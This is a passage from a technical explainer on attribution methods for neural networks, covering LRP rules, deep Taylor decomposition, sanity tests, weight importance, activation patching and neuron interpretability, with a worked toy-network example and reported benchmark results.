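Bach and colleagues introduced the constant $\varepsilon$ because messages can become extremely large when $z_j$ is close to zero. By the proof above, this can't happen in a ReLU network that uses the basic rule throughout, since $R_j$ shrinks along with $z_j$, but it can happen when a different rule in a higher layer has determined $R_j$. The constant also removes relevance, taking a larger share from units with smaller sums. With $\varepsilon = 1$, $h_2$ loses half of its relevance and $h_1$ loses a fifth.

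The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. It replaces each weight $w_{ij}$ with $w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+$, where $w_{ij}^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k a_k (w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^+)} R_j$$

Its purpose is to make the scores less noisy, according to Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*.

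The alpha-beta rule divides relevance separately among the positive contributions $z_{ij}^+$ and the negative contributions $z_{ij}^-$:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

Bach and colleagues write the rule with a plus sign and require $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so their $\beta$ is the negative of the one used here. The rule lets the user set how much evidence for and against the output counts. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only positive contributions receive relevance, and every score is positive or zero if the output is positive.

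| Rule, applied in both layers | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 2.89 | 2.28 | 5.16 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 4.9 | 2.1 | 7 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Positive contributions only | 5.25 | 1.75 | 7 |

The sum of 21 follows from the formula. The unit $h_1$ has no negative contributions, so the rule doubles its relevance and subtracts nothing. The rule conserves relevance only if every unit with nonzero relevance has contributions of both signs. That is much more likely in a layer with hundreds of inputs than in one with two.

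The basic rule and the positive-only rule both conserve the total relevance of 7, but they rank the inputs in opposite orders. Under the positive-only rule, $h_1$ receives all 7 and passes 5.25 to $x_1$ and 1.75 to $x_2$, while $h_2$ receives nothing. $x_2$ therefore loses the relevance it received under the basic rule for reducing $h_2$. A network that computed $1.75h_1$ and had no $h_2$ would get the same scores. As $\gamma$ grows, the gamma rule's scores move from those of the basic rule toward those of the positive-only rule, and a $\gamma$ of only about 0.07 is enough to reverse the order.

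These rules can also give inputs different scores in networks that compute the same function. For positive inputs, the toy network equals $2h_1 + 2x_2 - x_1 - \text{ReLU}(2x_2 - x_1)$. If we build it that way, with a hidden unit for each term, the positive contributions at (3, 1) are 8 and 2, and the positive-only rule gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 4.2 and 2.8. This is a defect if the goal is to explain the function, but less clearly one if the goal is to describe how a particular network computes it.

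### Deep Taylor decomposition

In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) describe the earlier choice of rules as mainly heuristic and try to derive rules from a principle. They treat a unit's relevance as a function of the layer below and look for a nearby point where that function is zero, called a root point. A first-order Taylor expansion around the root point then gives each input a share of the relevance equal to the function's slope for that input times the input's distance from the root point. Finding root points one unit at a time is easier than finding one for the whole network.

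Take $h_2$, which is 1 at (3, 1) and has slopes of 1 and −2. Its value is zero wherever $x_1 = 2x_2$, so there are many root points to choose from:

- From (0, 0), the shares are 3 and −2, as in the basic rule.
- From (2, 1), which we reach by lowering only the input with a positive weight, the shares are 1 and 0, as in the positive-only rule.
- From (2.8, 1.4), the closest root point to (3, 1), the shares are 0.2 and 0.8. They are proportional to the squares of the weights, so Montavon and colleagues call this the $w^2$ rule.

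These shares add up to 1. Montavon and colleagues want a root point that is close to the input and within the range of possible values. Since a hidden unit after a ReLU can't be negative, they use the positive-only rule in hidden layers. They use the $w^2$ rule for inputs that can take any value, and another variant for inputs with upper and lower limits, such as pixels. They also require that no score be negative, which assumes that nothing in the input counts against the output. That assumption is false for the toy network, where $h_2$ counts against the output. They prove that their rules conserve relevance and never give negative scores in a network that has one hidden layer, adds up that layer's outputs, and has no positive biases. In deeper networks they don't know the function that links a unit's relevance to the layer below, so they approximate it.

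Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that this theory does little to determine which scores are right. If the root points stay the same when the input changes slightly, the scores take a form similar to gradient times input. If the root points may move with the input, a suitable choice of them can justify any scores. The expansion is also valid only if the network has the same slopes at the root point as at the input, and in tests on a small network, many root points violated this condition. Deep Taylor decomposition has no equivalent of Shapley's axioms, which single out one formula. It is still useful for seeing which comparison a rule makes, but the user has to decide whether that comparison is the right one.

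### Attention and layer normalization

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain two operations that the rules above can't handle. A transformer represents each token (a piece of text or a patch of an image) as a list of numbers. For each token, an attention layer takes a weighted average of numbers called values, which are computed from all the tokens. The weights come from a softmax, which turns raw scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Both the weights and the values depend on the input, so the layer multiplies two variable quantities.

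Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 to give 2. Gradient times input assigns a relevance of 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the weight and 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the value, so the total relevance doubles from 2 to 4.

Layer normalization has the opposite problem. It subtracts the mean from a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. The numbers 3 and 1 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so they become 1 and −1. Any other pair with the larger number first gives the same result, so the slopes are all zero and gradient times input passes nothing down. With more than two numbers, the slopes can be nonzero, but the scores still add up to zero because multiplying all the numbers by the same positive amount doesn't change the result.

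*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes two ways to repair this. In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed treating the attention weights and the normalization statistics as constants, fixed at their values from the forward pass. The value of 4 then gets the whole 2. In the normalization example, with the standard deviation fixed at 1, the first result is half of the first number minus half of the second. The shares are 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1 again. But because this method holds the attention pattern fixed, its scores can't reflect an input that mattered only because it directed the network's attention elsewhere.

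AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, also sends relevance through the attention weights. It divides the relevance of a product equally, so the weight and the value in the example get 1 each. A second rule passes the weights' share back through the softmax. If the softmax has inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$ with relevance $R_i$, then each input gets

$$x_i \left( R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j \right)$$

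This formula doesn't conserve relevance by itself. If all the raw scores are zero, for example, it passes nothing down.

Existing LRP software needs new rules for each new kind of layer. To avoid this, Lee and Millan Arias built DynamicLRP, which has rules for 47 elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, from which software libraries build whole networks. These libraries save only the numbers they need to compute gradients, so they don't save the terms of a sum, because its gradient doesn't depend on them. When numbers it needs are missing, DynamicLRP postpones the calculation (Lee and Millan Arias call this a promise), continues backwards until it can recover them, and then completes the postponed step. Its rules covered 99.92% of 31,465 operations in 15 kinds of network.

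The rule they suggest for addition is questionable. It divides relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each term. If a network adds 8 and −1 to get 7, the −1 receives a relevance of +0.78, although it lowered the result. In 2015, Bach and colleagues had used nearly the same rule as an example of one that conserves relevance but is unrealistic for many problems, because it gives every score the sign of the output.

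*Playing the Network Backward* treats the backward pass as a game between two players who choose routes from the output to the inputs. In a ReLU network, the game's standard settings reproduce the alpha-beta rule exactly. Other settings give new rules, including one that concentrates relevance on the strongest routes. For transformers, the game keeps the attention weights fixed, as Ali and colleagues do.

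### The perturbation test

Researchers usually compare LRP with other methods by ranking the inputs by score, replacing them one at a time from the highest score down, and plotting the output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly. They then repeat the test from the lowest score up, which should make the output fall slowly. The area under the second curve minus the area under the first measures faithfulness, meaning how well the ranking matches the network's behavior.

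For the toy network with zero as the replacement, removing $x_1$ first gives outputs of 7, 2 and 0, and removing $x_2$ first gives 7, 3 and 0. The positive-only rule ranks $x_1$ first, so it scores +1, and the basic rule scores −1. If we replace the inputs with −1 instead of 0, the result reverses, because removing $x_1$ gives an output of 0 and removing $x_2$ gives −1. The test also uses only the order of the scores, so it can't distinguish 5.25 and 1.75 from the Shapley values of 4 and 3.

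Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, ran this test on transformers that process the activity of genes in single cells. They trained a linear classifier on top of each model to identify the type of cell, then ranked the genes by their scores for the predicted type. Two of the models, built on the language models Pythia and Gemma, read a cell as a list of gene names. The third, scGPT, also takes the measured activity of each gene. Higher numbers are better:

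| Method | Pythia-410M | Gemma2-2B | scGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP with fixed attention weights | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP with AttnLRP's rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Attention rollout (attention weights only) | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

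LRP ranks first on all three models, narrowly on Pythia and by a wide margin on the other two. Neither set of attention rules is best on every model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the same test to choose the combination of LRP rules for each model, which gives LRP an advantage over methods with nothing to adjust. That could explain the small lead on Pythia, but probably not the lead on scGPT, where Integrated Gradients did worse than a random order.

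They also checked LRP on a model that predicts how cells respond when a gene is altered. They removed the input that identifies the altered gene and measured how much the model's predictions changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.814 with the relevance LRP assigned to that input.

*Playing the Network Backward* compares methods for a vision transformer on 565 photographs, after a search over 2,021 configurations on 50 other photographs. One test replaces pixels, starting with the most relevant, and a lower score is better. After the first 20% of replacements, AttnLRP had the best score, 6.43, compared with 6.64 for LRP with the gamma rule, 7.02 for an average of gradients over noisy copies of the image, and 8.08 for the plain gradient. The paper's own rule, with the settings that had been best at locating objects, scored 7.48, but it put 71% of its attribution inside the outline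 of the object, compared with 64% for AttnLRP and the gamma rule. A network can use the background, so a method can do better on the replacement test while putting less of its attribution on the object.

### Do the scores depend on the weights?

If someone replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers, its predictions become worthless, and an explanation of those predictions ought to change. Adebayo and colleagues turned this into a test in 2018. They randomize the layers one after another, starting from the output, and compare each new attribution map with the original. In their results, the maps from guided backpropagation, a method that discards negative gradients on the way down, hardly changed. (An error in their code made this look worse than it was in the early layers, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, discovered.)

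Sixt and colleagues found that several LRP rules fail too, and gave a mathematical reason. Under the positive-only rule, every unit divides its relevance into non-negative shares. Suppose each layer has two units. One passes 75% of its relevance to the first unit below and 25% to the second, and the other does the reverse. If all the relevance starts in one unit, the split is 75 to 25 after one layer, 62.5 to 37.5 after two, and 50.05 to 49.95 after ten. If it all starts in the other unit, the split after ten layers is 49.95 to 50.05. The starting point, which depends on the last layers and the class being explained, therefore has almost no effect on the result.

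In real networks the shares are unequal and differ between layers, but Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such layers has the same effect. They tested this on 200 images with two standard image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, by starting the backward pass from random relevance values. For nearly every modified rule they tried, different random starts produced almost the same pattern at the input, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means the patterns are proportional). On one photograph, the positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical.

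The basic rule doesn't have this problem, since it is gradient times input. Negative shares keep the differences from shrinking but can make them grow. If one unit passes on 150% and −50% and the other does the reverse, the difference between two starting points doubles in every layer. This fits another of their results, that the alpha-beta rule with large enough $\alpha$ and $\beta$ avoids the problem but produces noisy maps.

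Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, reply that the randomization test is a poor way to rank methods. Their group includes several of the people who developed LRP. They make three main points:

- Noise gets an excellent score. The test rewards maps that differ before and after randomization, and two maps of random numbers differ as much as anyone could want. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so gradient methods have an unfair advantage.
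- Some similarity is correct. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, then no random layer on top of them can respond to it, and a faithful map should leave the grass blank both times. Units with high values in the early layers also tend to contribute the most afterwards, whatever the random weights are.
- Randomization may barely change the network. In networks such as ResNet, skip connections carry a layer's input around it unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of a ResNet-34, the outputs for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original ones.

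They also ran a perturbation test on 1,000 photographs and three networks, replacing the highest-scoring regions with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one from the randomization test. They accept that an explanation should change somewhat when the weights change, so they would keep the randomization test as a yes-or-no check.

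This is a good answer to anyone who ranks methods by randomization, but it only partly answers Sixt and colleagues. The cat and spaniel maps came from a single network with its trained weights intact, so skip connections and leftover activity can't explain their similarity. Good results on the perturbation test don't justify it either because, as Sixt and colleagues note, most photographs in the usual collection show only one kind of object, and a map that highlights the object regardless of the class will do well on those. But Binder and colleagues mostly don't use the positive-only rule. One of their demonstrations combines the basic rule in the last layers with the gamma rule further down, and the argument about shares that are never negative doesn't apply directly to that combination. Sixt and colleagues tested a similar mixture, with the alpha-beta rule in the lower layers, and found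 that the last layers could then make parts of the map brighter or darker but couldn't change the details within those parts.

More recent work hasn't ended the dispute. *Playing the Network Backward* randomized all the layers of the vision transformer, and the maps from its version of the alpha-beta rule still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of any method it tested. Yet the routes that relevance took through the network changed about as much as they differ between two unrelated random networks. So the calculation depends on the weights, but much of that dependence disappears when we add up the routes that end at the same pixel. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) suggests reading such maps as pictures of the input information a network uses, not as scores for the inputs. If that is right, they can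 still show that a network uses a watermark, for example, but their values don't meaningfully divide the output among the inputs.

### Choosing the rules

In practice, people use different rules for different parts of the network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ in the last layer and the alpha-beta rule in the layers below to explain how a network classifies tissue images. Neither conservation nor deep Taylor decomposition determines these choices. Sarpong and Commey list a modified backward rule among the hidden choices that lead to failures, which is a reason to report every rule and its constants.

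Choosing rules by the perturbation test is reasonable if the user wants to know which inputs would change the output most if removed. The choice should then be made on separate data, and the replacement value needs its own justification. A simpler precaution is to repeat the analysis with a second set of rules. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replaced AttnLRP's rules with fixed attention weights in part of their gene-alteration model, the two rankings had correlations of 0.999 and 0.946, depending on which cells they included. Their conclusions about that model therefore don't depend on this choice. The toy network would fail the same check. The best AttnLRP settings for locating objects in *Playing the Network Backward* include a $\gamma$ of 0.25 for one type of layer and 0.05 for another. At (3, 1) in the toy network, a $\gamma$ of 0.25 ranks $x_1$ above $x_2$, while 0.05 reverses the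 order.

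## Attributing an output to weights and internal components

LRP gives a score to every hidden unit and connection it passes through on its way back to the inputs. Some researchers want these scores in order to learn which parts of the network produced an output. In a regression whose variables share a scale, a larger coefficient means a more important variable, and the software prints a standard error beside each coefficient. A network's weights look like coefficients, but this resemblance does not by itself justify reading them in the same way.

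### Why the size of a weight means little

Take the toy network $f(x_1, x_2) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2)$, multiply the two weights into $h_1$ by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 0.2\,\text{ReLU}(10x_1 + 10x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2)$$

For any positive $c$, $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$, so $h_1$ becomes ten times as large and the smaller outgoing weight cancels the increase. At (3, 1), $h_1$ is now 40 and contributes 0.2 × 40 = 8, the same as before. The function is the same at every input, but the outgoing weight of $h_1$, which used to tie for the largest of the six, is now the smallest. Deleting it as unimportant would change the output at (3, 1) from 7 to −1.

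The order of the hidden units is arbitrary too. If we list $h_2$ first, the function stays the same, but the weight from $x_2$ into the first hidden unit changes from 1 to −2. A layer of 100 units has about $9 \times 10^{157}$ possible orders. Two training runs could therefore learn the same function with different weights.

The usual basis for standard errors doesn't hold for the weights of a ReLU network. A standard error estimates how much a coefficient would vary if we collected new data and fitted the model again. The standard formula assumes that one set of values fits best and that the loss curves upward in every direction away from it, with a sharper curve giving a smaller standard error. But the loss doesn't change when we rescale a hidden unit. In the model $v\,\text{ReLU}(wx)$ with positive $x$ and $w$, for example, the data can determine only the product $vw$, so $v = 2$ and $w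 = 1$ fit exactly as well as $v = 0.2$ and $w = 10$. The curvature along that direction is zero, so the formula would require dividing by zero.

A significance test of whether a unit's outgoing weight is zero has a further problem. If the weight is zero, the unit's incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output. They then have no true values to estimate, but the standard theory of the test assumes that they do.

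An analyst can remove some of this freedom by adopting a convention, such as requiring the squares of each unit's incoming weights to add up to 1 and sorting the units by a fixed rule. A training penalty on large weights also favors one scale. But the ranking of the weights then depends partly on the convention or the penalty. Questions about the function itself, such as whether it depends on $x_2$, have the same answer in every version of the network.

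### Connection-weight measures

Older measures use the weights to score the importance of each input. In 1991, Garson proposed dividing each hidden unit's outgoing weight among the inputs in proportion to their weights into that unit, ignoring signs. In the toy network, the outgoing weight of 2 from $h_1$ splits into 1 and 1, and the outgoing weight of 1 from $h_2$ splits into 1/3 and 2/3. This gives 44% of the importance to $x_1$ and 56% to $x_2$. In the rescaled network the same procedure gives 36% and 64%, although the function hasn't changed. Gedeon's measure, from 1997, multiplies such shares along each route through several layers, and gives the same percentages here.

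Olden and Jackson (2002) kept the signs of the weights. They multiplied the weights along each route from an input to the output and added up the products. For $x_1$ this gives 1 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 1, and for $x_2$ it gives 1 × 2 + (−2) × (−1) = 4. Rescaling or swapping hidden units doesn't change these sums. But the measure leaves out the ReLUs, so the sums match the toy network's slopes only when both hidden units are active. At (1, 1), where $h_2$ is off, the slopes are 2 and 2.

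Researchers prune networks by scoring each weight and deleting the low-scoring ones to save computation. The simplest rule deletes the smallest weights, so it has the same scaling problem. LeCun, Denker and Solla's *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990) estimated how much the training loss would rise if a weight were deleted, using half the squared weight times the curvature of the loss. Rescaling doesn't change this score, because the curvature shrinks as the squared weight grows. The score measures the effect on average loss, so it doesn't explain any one output.

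Researchers still use connection weights to rank variables. In *Disentangling Liquidity-Constrained from Strategic Default*, Bandyopadhyay (2026) trained a network on 91,767 commercial mortgages and ranked its 33 variables by Gedeon's measure. A property's income ranked above the loan-to-value ratio, which was not the case in any of the other five models. Bandyopadhyay attributes this order to the network's ability to capture interactions, and found the same order after leaving out other variables and after training only on data from before the 2008 crisis.

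The scaling of the inputs could also explain it. Bandyopadhyay mapped each variable's minimum to 0 and its maximum to 1. The highest income is about $1.09 billion, but the middle half of the records lie between $268,000 and $1.1 million, less than a thousandth of the range. For the loan-to-value ratio, the middle half covers about 9% of the range. To respond equally to typical differences in both, a network needs weights about 120 times as large on income, and Gedeon's measure would count those weights as importance. Repeating the measure on other subsets of the data doesn't remove this problem. The network was also hardly more accurate than the tree-based models. It misclassified 7% of the later loans in the worst delinquency category, while the two tree-based models misclassified 7% and 8%. Shuffling each variable's values and measuring the network's loss would be a better check.

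### Weight times gradient

If the aim is to credit weights for a single output, we can reuse gradient times input and multiply each weight by the slope of the output with respect to it. At (3, 1):

| Connection | Weight | Slope | Weight × slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$ to $h_1$ | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| $x_2$ to $h_1$ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $x_1$ to $h_2$ | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| $x_2$ to $h_2$ | −2 | −1 | 2 |
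| $h_1$ to output | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| $h_2$ to output | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The rescaling doesn't change these scores. When the first weight goes from 1 to 10, its slope falls from 6 to 0.6, so their product is still 6. The scores also equal the amounts that LRP's basic rule passes along each connection.

The four scores in the first layer add up to 7, and so do the two in the second. This happens because the network has no biases, so scaling all the weights in one layer by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor. All six scores add up to 14, twice the output, because the layers are successive stages of one calculation and each accounts for the whole 7. With ten such layers, the total would be ten times the output. A weight can reasonably be said to account for a share of its own layer's contribution, but a ranking or sum over the whole network counts the output once per layer.

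The scores are local in another way. If we set the weight from $x_1$ to $h_2$ to zero, the sum into $h_2$ becomes −2, the ReLU turns this into 0, and the output rises by only 1, to 8. The connection's score of −3 suggests that the output would rise by 3.

### Hidden units and learned directions

A single weight is rarely interpretable, so most current work attributes outputs to larger parts. In the toy network, the natural parts are the hidden units, which LRP's basic rule scored 8 and −1. Rescaling doesn't change these scores, and swapping the units only changes their labels.

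A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Attention layers consist of several attention heads, which move information between tokens. They alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which are ordinary hidden layers applied to each token separately. Researchers usually use "neuron" to mean a hidden unit in one of these blocks. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

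Because these contributions add up, a researcher can directly calculate how much each one raises or lowers the score of a particular next word. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) points out that this calculation omits a neuron's effect on later layers, which may be the main reason a neuron in an early layer matters.

Researchers also attribute outputs to directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons or numbers in the residual stream. One way to find these directions, called features, is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns many directions and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of only a few of them. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) instead builds features from small groups of neurons that are active together, and reports that adding these features to a model's activations steers its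 output better than adding features from autoencoders.

Explaining a model's behavior can take far fewer autoencoder features than neurons. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, studied how Pythia-70M, a small language model, matches verbs to their subjects. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons explained only half of it. But autoencoders reproduce activations imperfectly, and when the researchers removed the part of the residual stream that the features had failed to reproduce, performance collapsed. The model therefore depends on something the features don't describe.

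### Patching and its approximations

Whatever the parts are, the most direct way to measure a part's effect is to change it and run the network again. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on a second input, saves the value $a'$ of some component, then runs the original input $x$ with that component's own value $a$ overwritten:

$$c = f(x \mid a \leftarrow a') - f(x)$$

Patching is occlusion applied to an internal component, with the second input as the baseline. If the original input is (3, 1) and the second is (1, 1), patching $h_1$ sets it to 2 and changes the output from 7 to 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, an effect of −4. Patching $h_2$ instead sets it to 0 and changes the output from 7 to 8, an effect of +1. With (0, 0) as the second input, the effect of patching $h_1$ would be −8.

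Patching needs a separate run for every component, which is too slow for a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change by a slope:

$$\hat{c} = (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}$$

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. It is exact for the toy network's hidden units, because the output is a weighted sum of them. For the input $x_1$, it gives (1 − 3) × 1 = −2, but the real effect is −3.

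Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the formula but replaces the slope with a coefficient from LRP, the component's relevance divided by its activation. In a network of ReLUs and weighted sums, LRP's basic rule gives the ordinary slope, so RelP would change nothing in the toy network. Many language models use smoother functions, such as GELU, which multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. At $z = -0.75$ the multiplier is about 0.23, so the output is −0.17. This is the bottom of a dip in the function, where the slope is almost zero. If we patch $z$ to 0, the output rises by 0.17, but the slope-based estimate is almost zero. RelP holds the multiplier fixed and correctly predicts a rise of 0.75 × 0.23, or 0.17. If we patch $z$ to 1 instead, the output rises by 1.01. RelP predicts only 0.40, but the slope-based estimate is still almost zero. RelP also holds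 the standard deviation in layer normalization fixed.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested this on sentences of the form "Then, B and A went to the shop. B gave a drink to", where the model should continue with A. The second input in each of 100 pairs swapped the two names. They computed the correlation between each method's estimates and the effects from real patching. Four of their eight models show the range, with attribution patching first and RelP second in each cell:

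| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models. The gains for attention were mostly small, perhaps because RelP was applied without a special rule for it. The last row is more worrying, because RelP's estimates for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, are only a moderate guide to what patching would find. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the estimated effects are the right size, and a few components with very large effects can produce a high correlation almost by themselves.

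All of these methods need a second input, and there isn't always a natural one. Jantsch and colleagues avoid the need for one by starting from the direction in the residual stream that raises the predicted word's score and passing it backwards through the layers. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every component. Where several quantities multiply each other, as in attention, the user sets what share of the credit each gets, and the result depends on those shares.

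### Learning the scores

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains an attribution score for each component. Each training step picks a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ components with the highest scores, patches the rest with values from a second input, and adjusts the scores to preserve the network's answer. The result is a ranking in which the top 1%, the top 10% and so on each preserve as much of the network's behavior as possible. The ranking applies to a whole task rather than a single input. The method is related to earlier ones because a single training step gives, on average, a version of Integrated Gradients.

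Arora and colleagues' method scored 5.6 on a public benchmark for locating the components behind a behavior, and the runner-up scored 1.95. The benchmark measures how much of the network's preference for the right answer remains when only the top components are left unpatched, averaged over different numbers of components. A method that reproduced the full network's preference at every size would score about 1, so 5.6 means that the selected components prefer the right answer far more strongly than the full network does. This can happen in the toy network. If we keep $h_1$ and patch $h_2$ from (1, 1), the output rises from 7 to 8 because we have removed the unit that was lowering it. A method can therefore raise its score by leaving out components that count against the answer, although a complete account of the output would include them. Arora and colleagues recognize the problem and add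 a measure based only on whether the network still prefers the right answer, with more weight on small sets. Their method and Integrated Gradients score similarly on that measure.

The same procedure works for weights if there are two versions of a network to compare. Arora and colleagues compared language models before and after training to follow instructions, and learned which groups of weights to restore to their earlier values. In a model with 8 billion parameters, restoring 1% of them removed one trained behavior and changed scores on tests of general ability only slightly. Comparing versions avoids most of the difficulty with weights because the second version started from the first, so each weight has an obvious counterpart whose value is a sensible baseline, unlike zero.

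Parameter decomposition writes the weights of a single network as a sum of simpler parts, and looks for parts that the network needs only on some inputs. For instance, the hidden-layer weights of the toy network split into those feeding $h_1$ and those feeding $h_2$. At (1, 1) we can delete the second part without changing the output, but at (3, 1) we need both. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey train the parts together with a function that predicts which of them are necessary for each input. They test the predictions by randomly weakening the parts predicted to be unnecessary. Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire, interviewed in Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, expects this approach to suit attention and thinks that MLP blocks are already fairly tractable.

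### Does a neuron have one meaning?

A neuron's score of 8 is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the neuron represents. For years most researchers thought that this was usually impossible to know, because many neurons are polysemantic, that is, they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts must overlap. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* shows that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two concepts have strengths $u$ and $v$, and two neurons compute $u + v$ and $u - v$. Each neuron responds to both concepts, even though there are as many neurons as concepts. Both concepts can be recovered exactly, since half the sum of the neurons' values is $u$ and half their difference is $v$. In that case directions would be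 good variables even though individual neurons would not.

Several groups argued in 2026 that neurons are better variables than people had thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explanations using MLP neurons can be as short as those using autoencoder features. This is hard to reconcile with the figure of 1,500 neurons for Pythia-70M, although the models and procedures differ. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function and about 7% more have two related functions, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, but calls the claim a working hypothesis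 and says the 90% estimate depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one function.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what neurons add to the output, whereas most earlier work examined what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds "John" in response to two unrelated inputs, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

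The result is encouraging for explanations of a single output, which only require knowing what the neuron contributed in that case. A statistical variable, however, has to mean the same thing for everyone in the population. A neuron that responds to both hacking tools and evangelists has a consistent effect on the output, but its average activation wouldn't measure any one property of the texts.

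Cammarata's Goodfire colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) come closer to testing this second requirement in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They sorted each neuron's activity by which other parts of the network drove it and which used its output. Most neurons had a single or dominant role, though some were genuinely polysemantic. Given a short written description of a neuron, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, but this test was easy because the comparison passages were random text. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

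They also found that silencing the weakest 92.2% of activations among one large group of neurons raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a forum post by inneratom-ai (2026), repeated this kind of measurement on 23 models, counting the neurons each token needs if the loss may rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody could read a list that long, even if every neuron on it had a clear meaning. These counts are not evidence for or against the 90% figure, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

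Naming a neuron is increasingly reasonable when explaining one output of one network, but treating it as a variable in a study of the population is harder to justify, even if the neuron has a single meaning. Blood pressure is the same variable whichever model we fit, whereas a network trained again from a different random start may have no neuron that matches $h_2$. Deleting the neuron and retraining doesn't help either, because the remaining neurons in a large network can usually learn to replace it.

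## Correlated inputs: why attribution and statistical importance disagree

An attribution method and a statistical measure of importance can disagree about whether an input matters, even when the inputs are ordinary measurements and the model is perfect. This usually happens because the inputs are correlated.

### A measurement that helps only in company

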